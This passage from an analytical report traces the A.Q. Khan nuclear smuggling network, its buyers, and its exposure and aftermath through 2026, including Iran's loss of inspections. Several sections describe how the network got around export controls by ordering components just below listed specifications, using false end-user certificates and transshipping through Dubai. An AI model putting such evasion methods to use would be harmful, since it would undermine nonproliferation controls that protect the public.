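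Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted Khan there, and his thesis supervisor had recommended him for the job. But in May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. The Pakistanis asked him to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan needed the list as much as the blueprints, because its own industry could not make the parts.

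### Buying for Pakistan

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of uranium enrichment and his own laboratory, later renamed Khan Research Laboratories. Much of his early buying was fairly open. Two Dutch companies, for example, sold Pakistan 6,200 unfinished steel tubes for centrifuges. Dutch officials asked them not to, but had no specific export ban to enforce, and the order was too large for the companies to turn down.

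Even with the parts, an almost unlimited budget and Khan's experience among Europe's centrifuge engineers, Pakistan needed eight years to get a plant fully working. Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in 1978, but its plant at Kahuta was not fully operational until 1984. The centrifuges kept breaking down, and Breivik and Toft note that Pakistan could not buy solutions to some of the technical problems.

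### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Pakistan was moving to a better centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus older machines and parts. He reportedly also began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed. He could sell the surplus through the suppliers and shippers he already used. Western intelligence services noticed the larger orders but could not explain them, because they thought he was buying only for Pakistan.

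*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes a gradual shift to selling to foreign customers, which suited everyone involved because it meant more work for Khan's European partners. In the late 1980s Khan and his colleagues published technical papers containing details that Western governments kept classified. He wrote that he wanted "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy", but the papers also showed possible customers what he could offer.

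Albright and Hinderstein attribute Khan's sales to money, pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls. In *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, Pollack (2012) adds a craving for admiration as a motive. Khan spent heavily on schools, charities and buildings that bore his name, and his website listed 63 gold medals.

### How the network filled an order

The laboratory in Pakistan supplied designs and manufacturing manuals. Middlemen, many of them European engineers who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, found the materials, machine tools and workshops. Each workshop made a few kinds of parts and sent them to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, a document that states who will use the goods and for what. Companies in Dubai repackaged the parts and shipped them to the customer, who was supposed to assemble the centrifuges.

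Dubai suited this trade because its free-trade zone had few meaningful controls on goods passing through. Most of the items inspectors later found in Libya had come through Dubai, some more than once. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory, ran a family computer company in Dubai that became a front for the network's shipments and payments.

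A company needs a license to export any item on an export-control list, which usually defines items by their technical specifications. Most Western countries controlled complete centrifuges and their major parts but not the basic components, so the network could buy those without a license. It also ordered goods that fell just below the listed specifications, or in quantities too small to require a license. Many of the parts resembled those used in oil drilling or water treatment, so an ordinary workshop could make them without breaking the law or knowing what they were for.

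#### The Malaysian factory

In December 2001 Tahir signed a contract with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company whose factory had about 30 permanent staff. He said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminum in grades that needed no license. It made 14 kinds of component and sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had recommended, took back each drawing when the part was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003 and reportedly took his computer's hard disk.

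The centrifuge had about 100 different components, so SCOPE's staff saw only about a seventh of them. The police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge and said they would fit many industrial or household devices.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing. But much of the police account came from Tahir, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. American officials reportedly doubted the finding. The police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time. Laufer gives $13 million, as do Breivik and Toft, possibly because someone confused the currencies.

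#### The South African assembly

The South African part of the network began over dinner in Dubai in late 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, whether his company could make some piping. It could not, so Tahir offered him a commission for finding a company that could, which came to $1 million. Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's former enrichment program and now owned an engineering firm called Tradefin.

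Over three years, Tradefin built a two-story system of pipes, pumps and valves to feed uranium gas through 1,000 centrifuges. Tahir said it was for a refinery, and Wisser later told police he had thought it was for purifying water. Meyer admitted he knew it was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said Meyer did not know which country the plant was in. Meyer built the system in an open area of the factory, where visitors could see it.

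In May 2003 two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing the system. Workers at the factory then took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers, in the right order for reassembly. The containers were still there when South African police arrived the next year.

The network could therefore use both people it had deceived and people who had guessed what they were making. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who worked for Wisser and helped supervise the project, told the journalist Steve Coll that he had been three years from retirement. He thought reporting the work would cost him his job and part of his pension. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) draws on Coll's interviews and concludes that greed was the suppliers' main motive. Perkovich adds that they justified themselves by pointing out that a few countries kept nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone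 else.

### Iran, Iraq and North Korea

Iran was Khan's first major customer. In 1987 the network offered it centrifuges, parts, drawings and equipment for casting uranium metal. Iran later told the IAEA that it had bought only centrifuge designs and samples. In 1994 or 1995 Khan asked Tahir to ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases to the Dubai apartment where Khan stayed.

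Some of the machines were defective, and the Iranians resented paying full price for old equipment. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the network exported 500 machines to Iran in the mid-1990s, which could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. The drawings were probably more valuable, because they let Iranian engineers skip much difficult research. Investigators have not established whether Iran also received a weapon design. Iran and Pakistan deny it.

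Khan's offer to Iraq is better documented, although no sale followed. An Iraqi intelligence memo dated October 6, 1990, two months after the invasion of Kuwait, describes a meeting with a man who said he represented Khan. The man offered a bomb design and help with enriching uranium and building the weapon, and said Khan would obtain materials from Western Europe through a company Khan owned in Dubai. Pollack gives the price as $150 million, with a weapon promised in about three years.

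Iraq's nuclear scientists suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally. They still advised asking for a sample, but later told inspectors that none came. The Gulf War began three months after the meeting, so it may have cut the talks short. UN inspectors found the papers in 1995 among the documents at Hussein Kamel's farm. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and the IAEA could not determine whether it was genuine. But the offer closely resembles what the network later sold to Libya, which makes a forgery less likely.

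North Korea's purchases are the least well documented. Khan's laboratory worked on missiles as well as uranium, and Pakistan began missile cooperation with North Korea in 1992. Khan made at least 13 trips there. He later admitted sending centrifuges and other equipment as partial payment for missiles, while President Pervez Musharraf said Pakistan had paid in money. North Korea long denied having an enrichment program, but in late 2010 it showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant. Pollack reports that the machines resembled Pakistan's second model. The resemblance supports Khan's admission but does not show how much equipment he sent or who approved it.

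There may have been other customers. IAEA investigators found records of shipments they could not trace, and members of the network spoke of a "fourth customer". Pollack suggests this was India, because it uses similar centrifuges, but this is conjecture and he has no record of a sale. Syria's president said he had turned down a written offer in 2001.

### What Libya bought

Libya was the most ambitious customer but hesitated at first. Khan offered its officials centrifuge technology in January 1984, and they decided it was beyond the country's abilities. A deal in 1991 brought them some drawings and components, which they thought poor value. UN sanctions interrupted deliveries in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of it went to Iran instead, according to Iranian scientists cited in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

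Libya returned to the network in 1995 and eventually ordered an entire enrichment plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which could have made enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Khan could not fill such an order in his own workshops without someone noticing, so the network turned to factories such as SCOPE and Tradefin.

| What Libya sought | What it had by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|
| Older centrifuges for a pilot plant | 20 assembled machines and components for 200 more |
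| 10,000 newer centrifuges | Two samples and many components, but no rotating parts |
| Piping and pumps for the new plant | Nothing from South Africa, where the system was still in its containers |
| 20 tonnes of uranium gas | About 2 tonnes |
| A workshop to make its own components | Most of the machine tools and furnaces |
| Information on weapons | Documents on design and manufacture, with some parts missing |

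Libya is usually reported to have paid $100 million over about ten years. This was probably the total value of the sales, which also had to pay for parts, shipping and commissions, though some accounts describe it as Khan's earnings. A South African official valued Tradefin's equipment alone at about $33 million.

#### Why the equipment did not run

Libya told the IAEA that it had successfully tested a single centrifuge by October 2000. One centrifuge enriches very little uranium, so Libya then began to connect machines into groups of 9, 19 and 64. It had not finished any of the groups by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert, exaggerated only slightly when he told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans could not even get the centrifuges working.

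Libya lacked skilled people like those who had eventually solved Pakistan's problems at Kahuta. A foreign expert had spent about ten years, until 1992, trying to help Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they never produced one that worked. The network knew about this weakness and promised continuing technical help. It also arranged for seven or eight Libyans to go to Spain twice to learn to use a single machine tool.

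Iran bought much less from Khan than Libya did but had more engineers. By 2003 it was finishing a group of 164 connected centrifuges, more than twice as many as in the largest group Libya had attempted. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had started earlier, but it suggests that Khan's drawings were most useful to countries that already had the skills to use them.

The network also failed to deliver what it had promised. Tradefin was supposed to make the centrifuges' rotors, which are much harder to produce than casings or pipes. It gave up because it could not get the special steel in South Africa, and the network sent the lathe for the job back to Dubai and then on to Libya. Ordinary workshops could make many of the simpler parts, but even skilled operators could not have run a centrifuge without a rotor.

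Albright and Hinderstein thought that with the network's help, Libya could still have assembled the plant in about four or five years. It would have needed a new source of rotors, as well as advisers who stayed until the machines ran reliably. Files were much easier to supply, because the IAEA found that the network held much of its sensitive information electronically, including material on weapon design. Its members could therefore copy it for any number of customers.

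### Whether Khan acted alone

The term "non-state" fits Tahir, Wisser and the workshops, but it fits Khan less well because he ran a government laboratory until March 2001. Pakistan's government has maintained that he sold its technology for personal gain and without its knowledge, and he took sole responsibility in a televised confession in February 2004.

Some evidence supports that account. Khan ran his laboratory without outside oversight, and customs did not check what went in or out. Pakistani anti-corruption investigators found that he owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in the bank. The network seems to have arranged the Libyan order largely outside Pakistan, and it kept working on the order after Khan lost control of the laboratory.

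Other evidence suggests that the army was involved. In a private letter to his wife in December 2003, Khan wrote that one top general had asked him to supply Iran, and that another had taken a $3 million bribe from North Korea and told him to send equipment there. By then he expected to be arrested and had a strong reason to spread the blame. He later said at different times that he acted alone, that the army was responsible and that foreigners did it all. None of these statements is strong evidence without support from another source.

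In Iran's case, some support comes from American officials. Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told him in 1991 of an understanding to help Iran's nuclear program in return for oil and conventional weapons. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg had threatened him with a similar arrangement in 1990. Beg called Rowen's account a lie. He later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, but said Khan had assured him they were too outdated to help much.

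The sales to North Korea are the hardest to explain as private business, because the missiles North Korea supplied were for Pakistan's armed forces, and military officers from Khan's laboratory traveled with him. But officials could have approved the missile purchases without knowing that Khan was sending centrifuges in return. Musharraf denied that the government knew.

The evidence that the government tolerated Khan is stronger than the evidence that it directed him. Colleagues reportedly warned the authorities about him in 1998. Musharraf admitted in 2005 that he had long suspected Khan, yet in 2001 he had only removed him from the laboratory and offered him a post as an adviser. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, the laboratory's staff handed out brochures for nuclear equipment and told a reporter that the government had approved everything for export. Pakistani intelligence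 called the brochures fakes, but in 1999 the government had published an advertisement on how to export nuclear equipment, which makes the denial hard to believe.

Breivik and Toft doubt that Khan could have operated without at least the tacit acceptance of powerful people in the army or government. That seems right, though officials were probably more involved with some customers than with others. They had most to gain from dealings with North Korea. For Libya, the known evidence is mostly of private contracts and commissions, although Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium and centrifuges were flown there directly from Pakistan. Foreign investigators were never allowed to question Khan in person, so the case against particular officials remains unproven.

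### What the treaties did not cover

Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty by building centrifuges, and the IAEA had no right to inspect the plants where the designs and first machines came from.

Most of the countries where the parts were made had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its safeguards track nuclear material, and an aluminum casing contains none. Malaysia had not accepted the Additional Protocol, and its police held that the country had no duty to investigate exports, even of parts with only nuclear uses. The protocol requires governments to report exports of such parts, but if exporters had lied about their goods, a government would not have known there was anything to report.

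Supplier governments had a separate, voluntary arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export controls. Malaysia did not belong, and South Africa and Turkey belonged but enforced their controls poorly. South African and Turkish membership made some of the network's purchases easier, because members checked exports to one another less closely. Companies in those two countries could obtain equipment from other members with hardly any questions about its final use.

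The NPT bound two of the buyers, Libya and Iran. Libya had to report the uranium it imported and the centrifuge plant it was building, and Iran had similar duties. Both broke their agreements by not reporting. The IAEA was inspecting Libya's declared reactor at Tajura while the secret equipment was elsewhere, as had happened in Iraq.

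## How the Khan network was found and what was done about it, 1975 to 2026

The IAEA could not see Khan's trade, but several governments saw parts of it from the start. Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he joined FDO in 1972, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects. In October 1975, as official concern grew, FDO moved him off enrichment work, and two months later he left for Pakistan with the blueprints.

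### Early warnings and American restraint

According to Laufer, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that they could continue to monitor him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA had asked for Khan to be left free. Lubbers was recalling events from thirty years earlier. Laufer's chronology appeared the month after the broadcast, so the two accounts may not be independent.

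In *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk on his book about the network, Corera (2006) suggests that Western officials left Khan alone for a simpler reason: they did not believe a country like Pakistan could master enrichment.

In 1983 a Dutch court tried Khan in his absence, convicted him of nuclear espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not been properly summoned. Prosecutors did not retry him because they could not serve him in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken there.

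The United States knew much more about Pakistan's program by then. It cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning about the enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to get aid to the Afghan resistance. American law required the administration to certify each year that Pakistan did not have the bomb. Corera says the administration kept certifying this after it was "pretty obvious" that Pakistan had one, and that many people then in Congress felt they had been lied to. Iklé had warned of such choices in 1961.

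American officials may not have known in the 1980s that Khan was selling as well as buying. But he sold through the same companies and shippers he had bought from, so action against his purchasing might have prevented some of the later sales. European governments had a similar chance, because they monitored the suppliers' telephones and order books. One businessman told Corera he knew every deal he made with Khan was being watched.

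### Watching or stopping

In the late 1990s the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, began targeting the businessmen around Khan. By about 2000 they had a reasonably good idea that he was dealing with Libya, and they later had informants inside the network. American and British officials then disagreed about what to do. Corera reports in *The nuclear shopping-mall* that some wanted to keep watching until they knew all of Khan's customers and the full reach of his network, while others wanted to stop him quickly.

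Acting early risked catching only part of the network. When Pakistan removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001, his partners carried on with the Libyan order. Officials considered covert attacks on factories in Malaysia but ruled them out. They could also have asked other governments to arrest the suppliers, but would have had to convince those governments that the intelligence was sound, which might have exposed informants.

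Some of the delay had causes other than a deliberate choice to watch. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Preparations for the Iraq war also distracted officials. Corera describes the debate as stuck until Libya decided to talk.

Meanwhile, the deliveries continued. Libya received its two newer sample centrifuges in September 2000, its uranium gas in 2001 and its weapon plans in late 2001 or early 2002. From 2002, members of the network copied centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai.

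Suppose that another month of trade does harm *H*, that a later seizure or confession can undo a share *r* of it, and that the watchers gain knowledge worth *V* in that month. Watching is worthwhile only while

*V* > (1 − *r*)*H*.

For Libya's centrifuges, *r* turned out to be close to 1, because Libya never got them running and eventually gave them up. For a copied design, *r* is close to 0, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The officials who chose to watch could not have known that Libya would surrender its equipment, so they were partly lucky.

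### The exposure of Natanz

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran claimed the site was for studying the spread of deserts. When IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003, they found one hall with a group of connected centrifuges and a larger, empty hall with room for about 50,000. Olli Heinonen, a Finnish inspector who had worked on Iran for years, asked how the Iranians had done it, and his escort said they had done it "with information off the internet."

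A British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s later recognized the machines. They matched, to the millimeter, the Urenco models he remembered, and he remembered that Khan had worked there too. The agency therefore had physical evidence pointing to Khan that did not depend on a foreign intelligence service.

But the evidence came late. Iran had moved its centrifuge research in 1995 to the Kalaye Electric Company, a front company in suburban Tehran. By the time the inspectors reached Natanz, Iranian engineers had spent years learning to build centrifuges.

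### The BBC China and Libya's renunciation

On October 4, 2003, a German-flagged cargo ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), an article from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, repeats an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks took five containers to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from the factory in Malaysia.

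The two governments kept the seizure secret for some time. It gave them evidence they could show others without revealing all their informants, and they used it to press Pakistan and Libya.

The informants had not revealed every shipment. In March 2004 the same ship brought Libya another container of centrifuge parts. Libya reported it to the Americans and the IAEA and warned that other parts it had ordered might still arrive. If Libya had not been cooperating by then, outsiders might never have learned of the delivery.

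Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, publicly renounced his nuclear program in December 2003. He had been negotiating secretly with the United States and Britain since before the seizure. RUSI argues that the seizure left him less room to maneuver because it showed how much the two governments knew. The invasion of Iraq that spring and Libya's wish to escape its isolation may also have influenced him, and these causes are hard to separate.

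Libya nearly faced the same dilemma as Iraq. Corera says the Libyans feared that the Americans and British would learn all they could and then invade without making a deal. CIA and MI6 officers inspected the program on two secret visits, and even then they struggled to get the Libyans to admit to everything. But Qaddafi had better reason than Saddam to expect something in return for a confession, because the Americans and British were willing to make a deal.

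### Confession and prosecutions

A few months before Libya's announcement, the CIA's director, George Tenet, confronted President Musharraf in a New York hotel room with details of Khan's activities. Secretary of State Colin Powell phoned Musharraf in late January 2004. On February 4 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, to what he called an "error of judgment". Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest.

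Corera thinks Khan got these terms partly because he knew who else in Pakistan had been involved and because he had smuggled evidence out of the country. Khan was also too popular for Musharraf to hand over to foreigners. The United States and the IAEA had to send their questions through Pakistan's intelligence service, which may have had its own reasons to hide the answers. A Pakistani court ended the house arrest in 2009, and Khan died in 2021.

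His partners in other countries had no such protection, but prosecutors struggled to convict them. They had to prove that a supplier knew his parts were for a weapons program, and a supplier could say he thought they were for the oil industry. Much of the evidence was secret intelligence that the agencies did not want to share. By September 2006, when Corera spoke, the German trial of Gotthard Lerch, an important associate of Khan accused of helping Libya, had collapsed, and cases in Switzerland and South Africa had stalled.

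Some convictions followed. South African courts gave Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges suspended sentences, and a German court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years in 2008. A Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012 but did not send them back to prison, where they had already spent time awaiting trial. A small chance of a short sentence does little to deter people who can earn sums like Wisser's $1 million commission.

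### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to ban private individuals and companies from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also control the export, transit and financing of related materials. Countries could choose not to join the NPT or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the Council used its power to make this resolution binding on every UN member.

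The resolution closed a large legal gap, but it depends on national governments for enforcement, and each government decides which controls are appropriate. A Security Council committee collects reports and helps arrange assistance, but it can't inspect a port or punish a government that does little. Malaysia didn't pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

Better laws would probably have helped most in Dubai, where officials could have checked who was really receiving the repackaged goods. Such laws would have helped less at the Malaysian factory, because even nuclear experts could not identify the parts it made with certainty.

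The resolution also defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That covers the suppliers, but whether it would have covered Khan depends on how much the Pakistani government knew and approved. The resolution also bars governments from helping non-state actors get these weapons, but Khan's customers were other governments.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

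President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative on May 31, 2003. Eleven countries agreed to cooperate in interdiction (stopping and seizing shipments on their way to the buyer). The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) credits the initiative with the seizure from the BBC China and says it gives countries broad powers to board ships.

Both claims need qualifying. The initiative created no new legal powers, so governments still need authority under existing law. On the high seas, they generally need permission from the country where the ship is registered. Governments could also intercept shipments without the initiative. In April 2003, the month before Bush announced it, German authorities intercepted a ship carrying aluminum tubes to North Korea, apparently for centrifuge casings.

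The initiative could speed up such operations by getting governments to agree in advance to help one another, but it could not supply the information that made the Taranto seizure possible. Without such information, a government would have to search a large amount of ordinary trade to find the right containers. The network could also send goods by air directly from Pakistan, and no naval patrol could intercept a design sent electronically.

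### What nobody could recall

Investigators never established how many copies of Khan's designs existed or who received them, and they never fully identified the rumored fourth customer.

In late 2005 IAEA inspectors in Iran found boxes of documents that Iranian officials would not let them take away. One document looked like the instructions Libya had handed over for making a nuclear warhead. Iran said the network had given it the document without being asked. No one can check this claim without better records or a chance to question the people who sent the document.

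North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges from Khan around 2000. The plant it showed visitors in 2010 appeared to contain about 2,000 working machines. Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models since receiving Khan's drawings.

RUSI notes that researchers disagree about how much credit Khan deserves for this. Both countries also bought equipment through their own secret networks, and a determined government might learn to build centrifuges without such a supplier. But once engineers can design and build their own machines, arresting the original supplier will no longer stop them.

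### Iran's program after 2003

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and by 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program. A 2015 agreement with six world powers capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreement's limits.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had moved some elsewhere. Iran also stopped following a rule requiring it to report any new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule normally requires design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives, when the plant may already be mostly built.

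On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants. They also ended almost daily inspections, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

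#### The missing uranium

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), published in June, gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's uranium stock, which is for the day the bombing began. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. If enriched further to about 90 per cent, this would be enough for about ten weapons by the agency's measure. Iran also had about 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium gas.

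In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the pictures whether the vehicles had taken any away. The agency also wants to inspect a recently declared fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned their first visit for June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked, and that they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

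#### Failed attempts to restore inspections

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran canceled the agreement that November. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a longer war. The IAEA later reported damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use.

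In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, signaled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). By mid-November they had been able to visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council again on September 9, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, can veto action there. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement published by the UK government, the four Western governments that proposed the resolution said the board had waited more than a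 year after its finding to give Iran time to cooperate. They added that the Council had already reinstated its six earlier resolutions in 2025.

Grossi wrote in a report of November 13, 2026 that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is not a finding that Iran had diverted any. Five days later he told reporters that the agency did not know where the material was or what had happened to it, and that Iran now wanted a wider political deal before inspectors returned, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

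Iranian officials have set other conditions. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors could not return until the war had permanently ended, and that their visits were probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the IAEA must first condemn the attacks. His remarks are quoted in *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran.

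Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons program than it would be in peacetime. A government that expects more bombing has reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon. But the refusal still leaves other governments unable to rule out a weapons program. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

Grossi told the Security Council on October 28 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This offers some reassurance about the plants whose locations the agency knows, but little evidence of whether Iran has installed centrifuges elsewhere.

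## How long the cheating lasted and who exposed it: the cases compared

Outsiders had some early warning in every case, but evidence strong enough to act on came years later. The table lists Iraq's nuclear and biological programs separately because different evidence exposed each.

| | Soviet germ weapons | Iraq's nuclear program | Iraq's germ weapons | Khan network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption that failed** | Cheating leaves signs that outsiders can see | Inspectors look in the right places | Cheating leaves visible signs; proof brings a response | Governments control the technology |
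| **First warning** | Anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Purchases for centrifuges before 1991 | Iraq's admission of "defensive" research, August 1991 | Orders larger than Pakistan needed, 1980s |
| **Decisive evidence** | An inside account of Biopreparat | Photographs of enrichment equipment on trucks | Growth medium that Iraq could not explain | Centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China |
| **Its source** | A defector | Inspectors, guided by satellites and a defector | Suppliers' records and Iraq's own hospital figures | Informants inside the network |
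| **Detection lag** | 14.6 years | About 9.5 years | 4.2 years | About 16 years |
| **What followed** | Private protests and visits; military laboratories stayed closed | Iraq admitted the program; inspectors destroyed the equipment | Fuller admissions after Hussein Kamel defected; sanctions continued | Libya gave up its program; Pakistan pardoned Khan |

The case of Iraq's germ weapons falls under two assumptions. Until 1995 the main problem was that inspectors could enter the plants but could not tell what they were for. After that, Security Council members increasingly disagreed about what to do.

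### Counting the lags

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, and Vladimir Pasechnik defected 14 years and 7 months later, in late October 1989.

According to a United Nations chronology, Iraq denied having a biological weapons program on April 18, 1991, and admitted to an offensive one on July 1, 1995, about 4.2 years later. Biological inspectors were in the country for all but the first three and a half months of that period.

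Khan's network made its first deal with Iran in 1987, and American and Italian officials seized the BBC China's cargo in October 2003. The lag could be from 15.8 to 16.8 years, depending on the month of the deal. For Iraq's nuclear program, the lag runs from late 1981, when Iraq set up its secret enrichment office, to the photographs of June 1991.

Other start and end points are defensible. The Soviet lag grows to about 17 years if it ends with Boris Yeltsin's public admission in 1992. The Khan lag shrinks to about 13 years if it ends around 2000, when American and British intelligence had a fairly good idea that he was dealing with Libya. Iraq's 4.2 years measure how long it lied to the inspectors. For most of that time it was hiding a past program, since it had apparently destroyed its germ weapons in 1991. Counting from 1988, when Iraq built its main plant, gives about seven years.

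Inspectors probably helped cut the lag from fifteen years in the Soviet case to four in Iraq's, but Iraq had also lost a war, was under sanctions and had to let inspectors go anywhere. The Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower that had accepted no inspections of its biological sites.

### What each source contributed

Defectors could explain what a program was for. Pasechnik had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, and Kanatjan Alibekov, who left in 1992, had run one of its largest production plants, according to University of Maryland slides (2013). Together they could describe much of the organization, but Western governments could not choose when either man would leave. The Spectator (1993), which published Pasechnik's first interview, reported that his arrival confirmed suspicions British officials already held. Without those suspicions, they might have found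 his story harder to believe.

Hussein Kamel knew about Iraq's deception because he had helped organize it. The Iraq Survey Group lists him as the official who ordered the removal of evidence of the germ program in April 1991, while the weapons stayed at their deployment sites.

UNSCOM traced the missing growth medium without a defector or a suspect building, using suppliers' records that Iraq did not control, though the gap could show only that something was wrong. Tucker suggests that UNSCOM's findings exposed outright lies by senior Iraqi officials, and that the resulting tension within the regime may have contributed to Kamel's defection. If so, UNSCOM's accounting work deserves part of the credit that usually goes to Kamel.

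Inspectors could test a cover story on the spot. At Al Hakam, they found a drying machine whose output was unsuitable for the pesticide Iraq claimed to make there. Tucker also credits repeated interviews with Iraqi scientists over several years, in which inspectors kept returning to contradictions. Officials had rehearsed their answers but sometimes revealed something by accident.

Inspectors used satellite images and informants' tips to decide where to go, and could then check whether the information was right. In July 1991 American satellite images appeared to show undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base. UNSCOM sent a team to Iraq within 48 hours and found that the missiles were decoys, which the United States would have counted as real from the images alone.

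UNSCOM also sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with details of sites Iraq had left out. In November 1995, according to the UN chronology, Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile components bound for Iraq. Iraq denied having tried to buy them. UNSCOM traced the purchase to Iraqi authorities and missile facilities, and recovered similar parts from the Tigris, where Iraqis involved in the purchase had reportedly dumped them. The inspectors would have had much less to investigate without Jordan's seizure, but the seizure alone would not have disproved Iraq's denial.

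Some wider evidence suggests that inspections and intelligence improve each other. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, the political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British and German agencies judged foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. Their estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even though the inspectors checked only declared plants. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, similarly argues that a secret weapons program is more likely to be detected if the country also has a civilian nuclear program.

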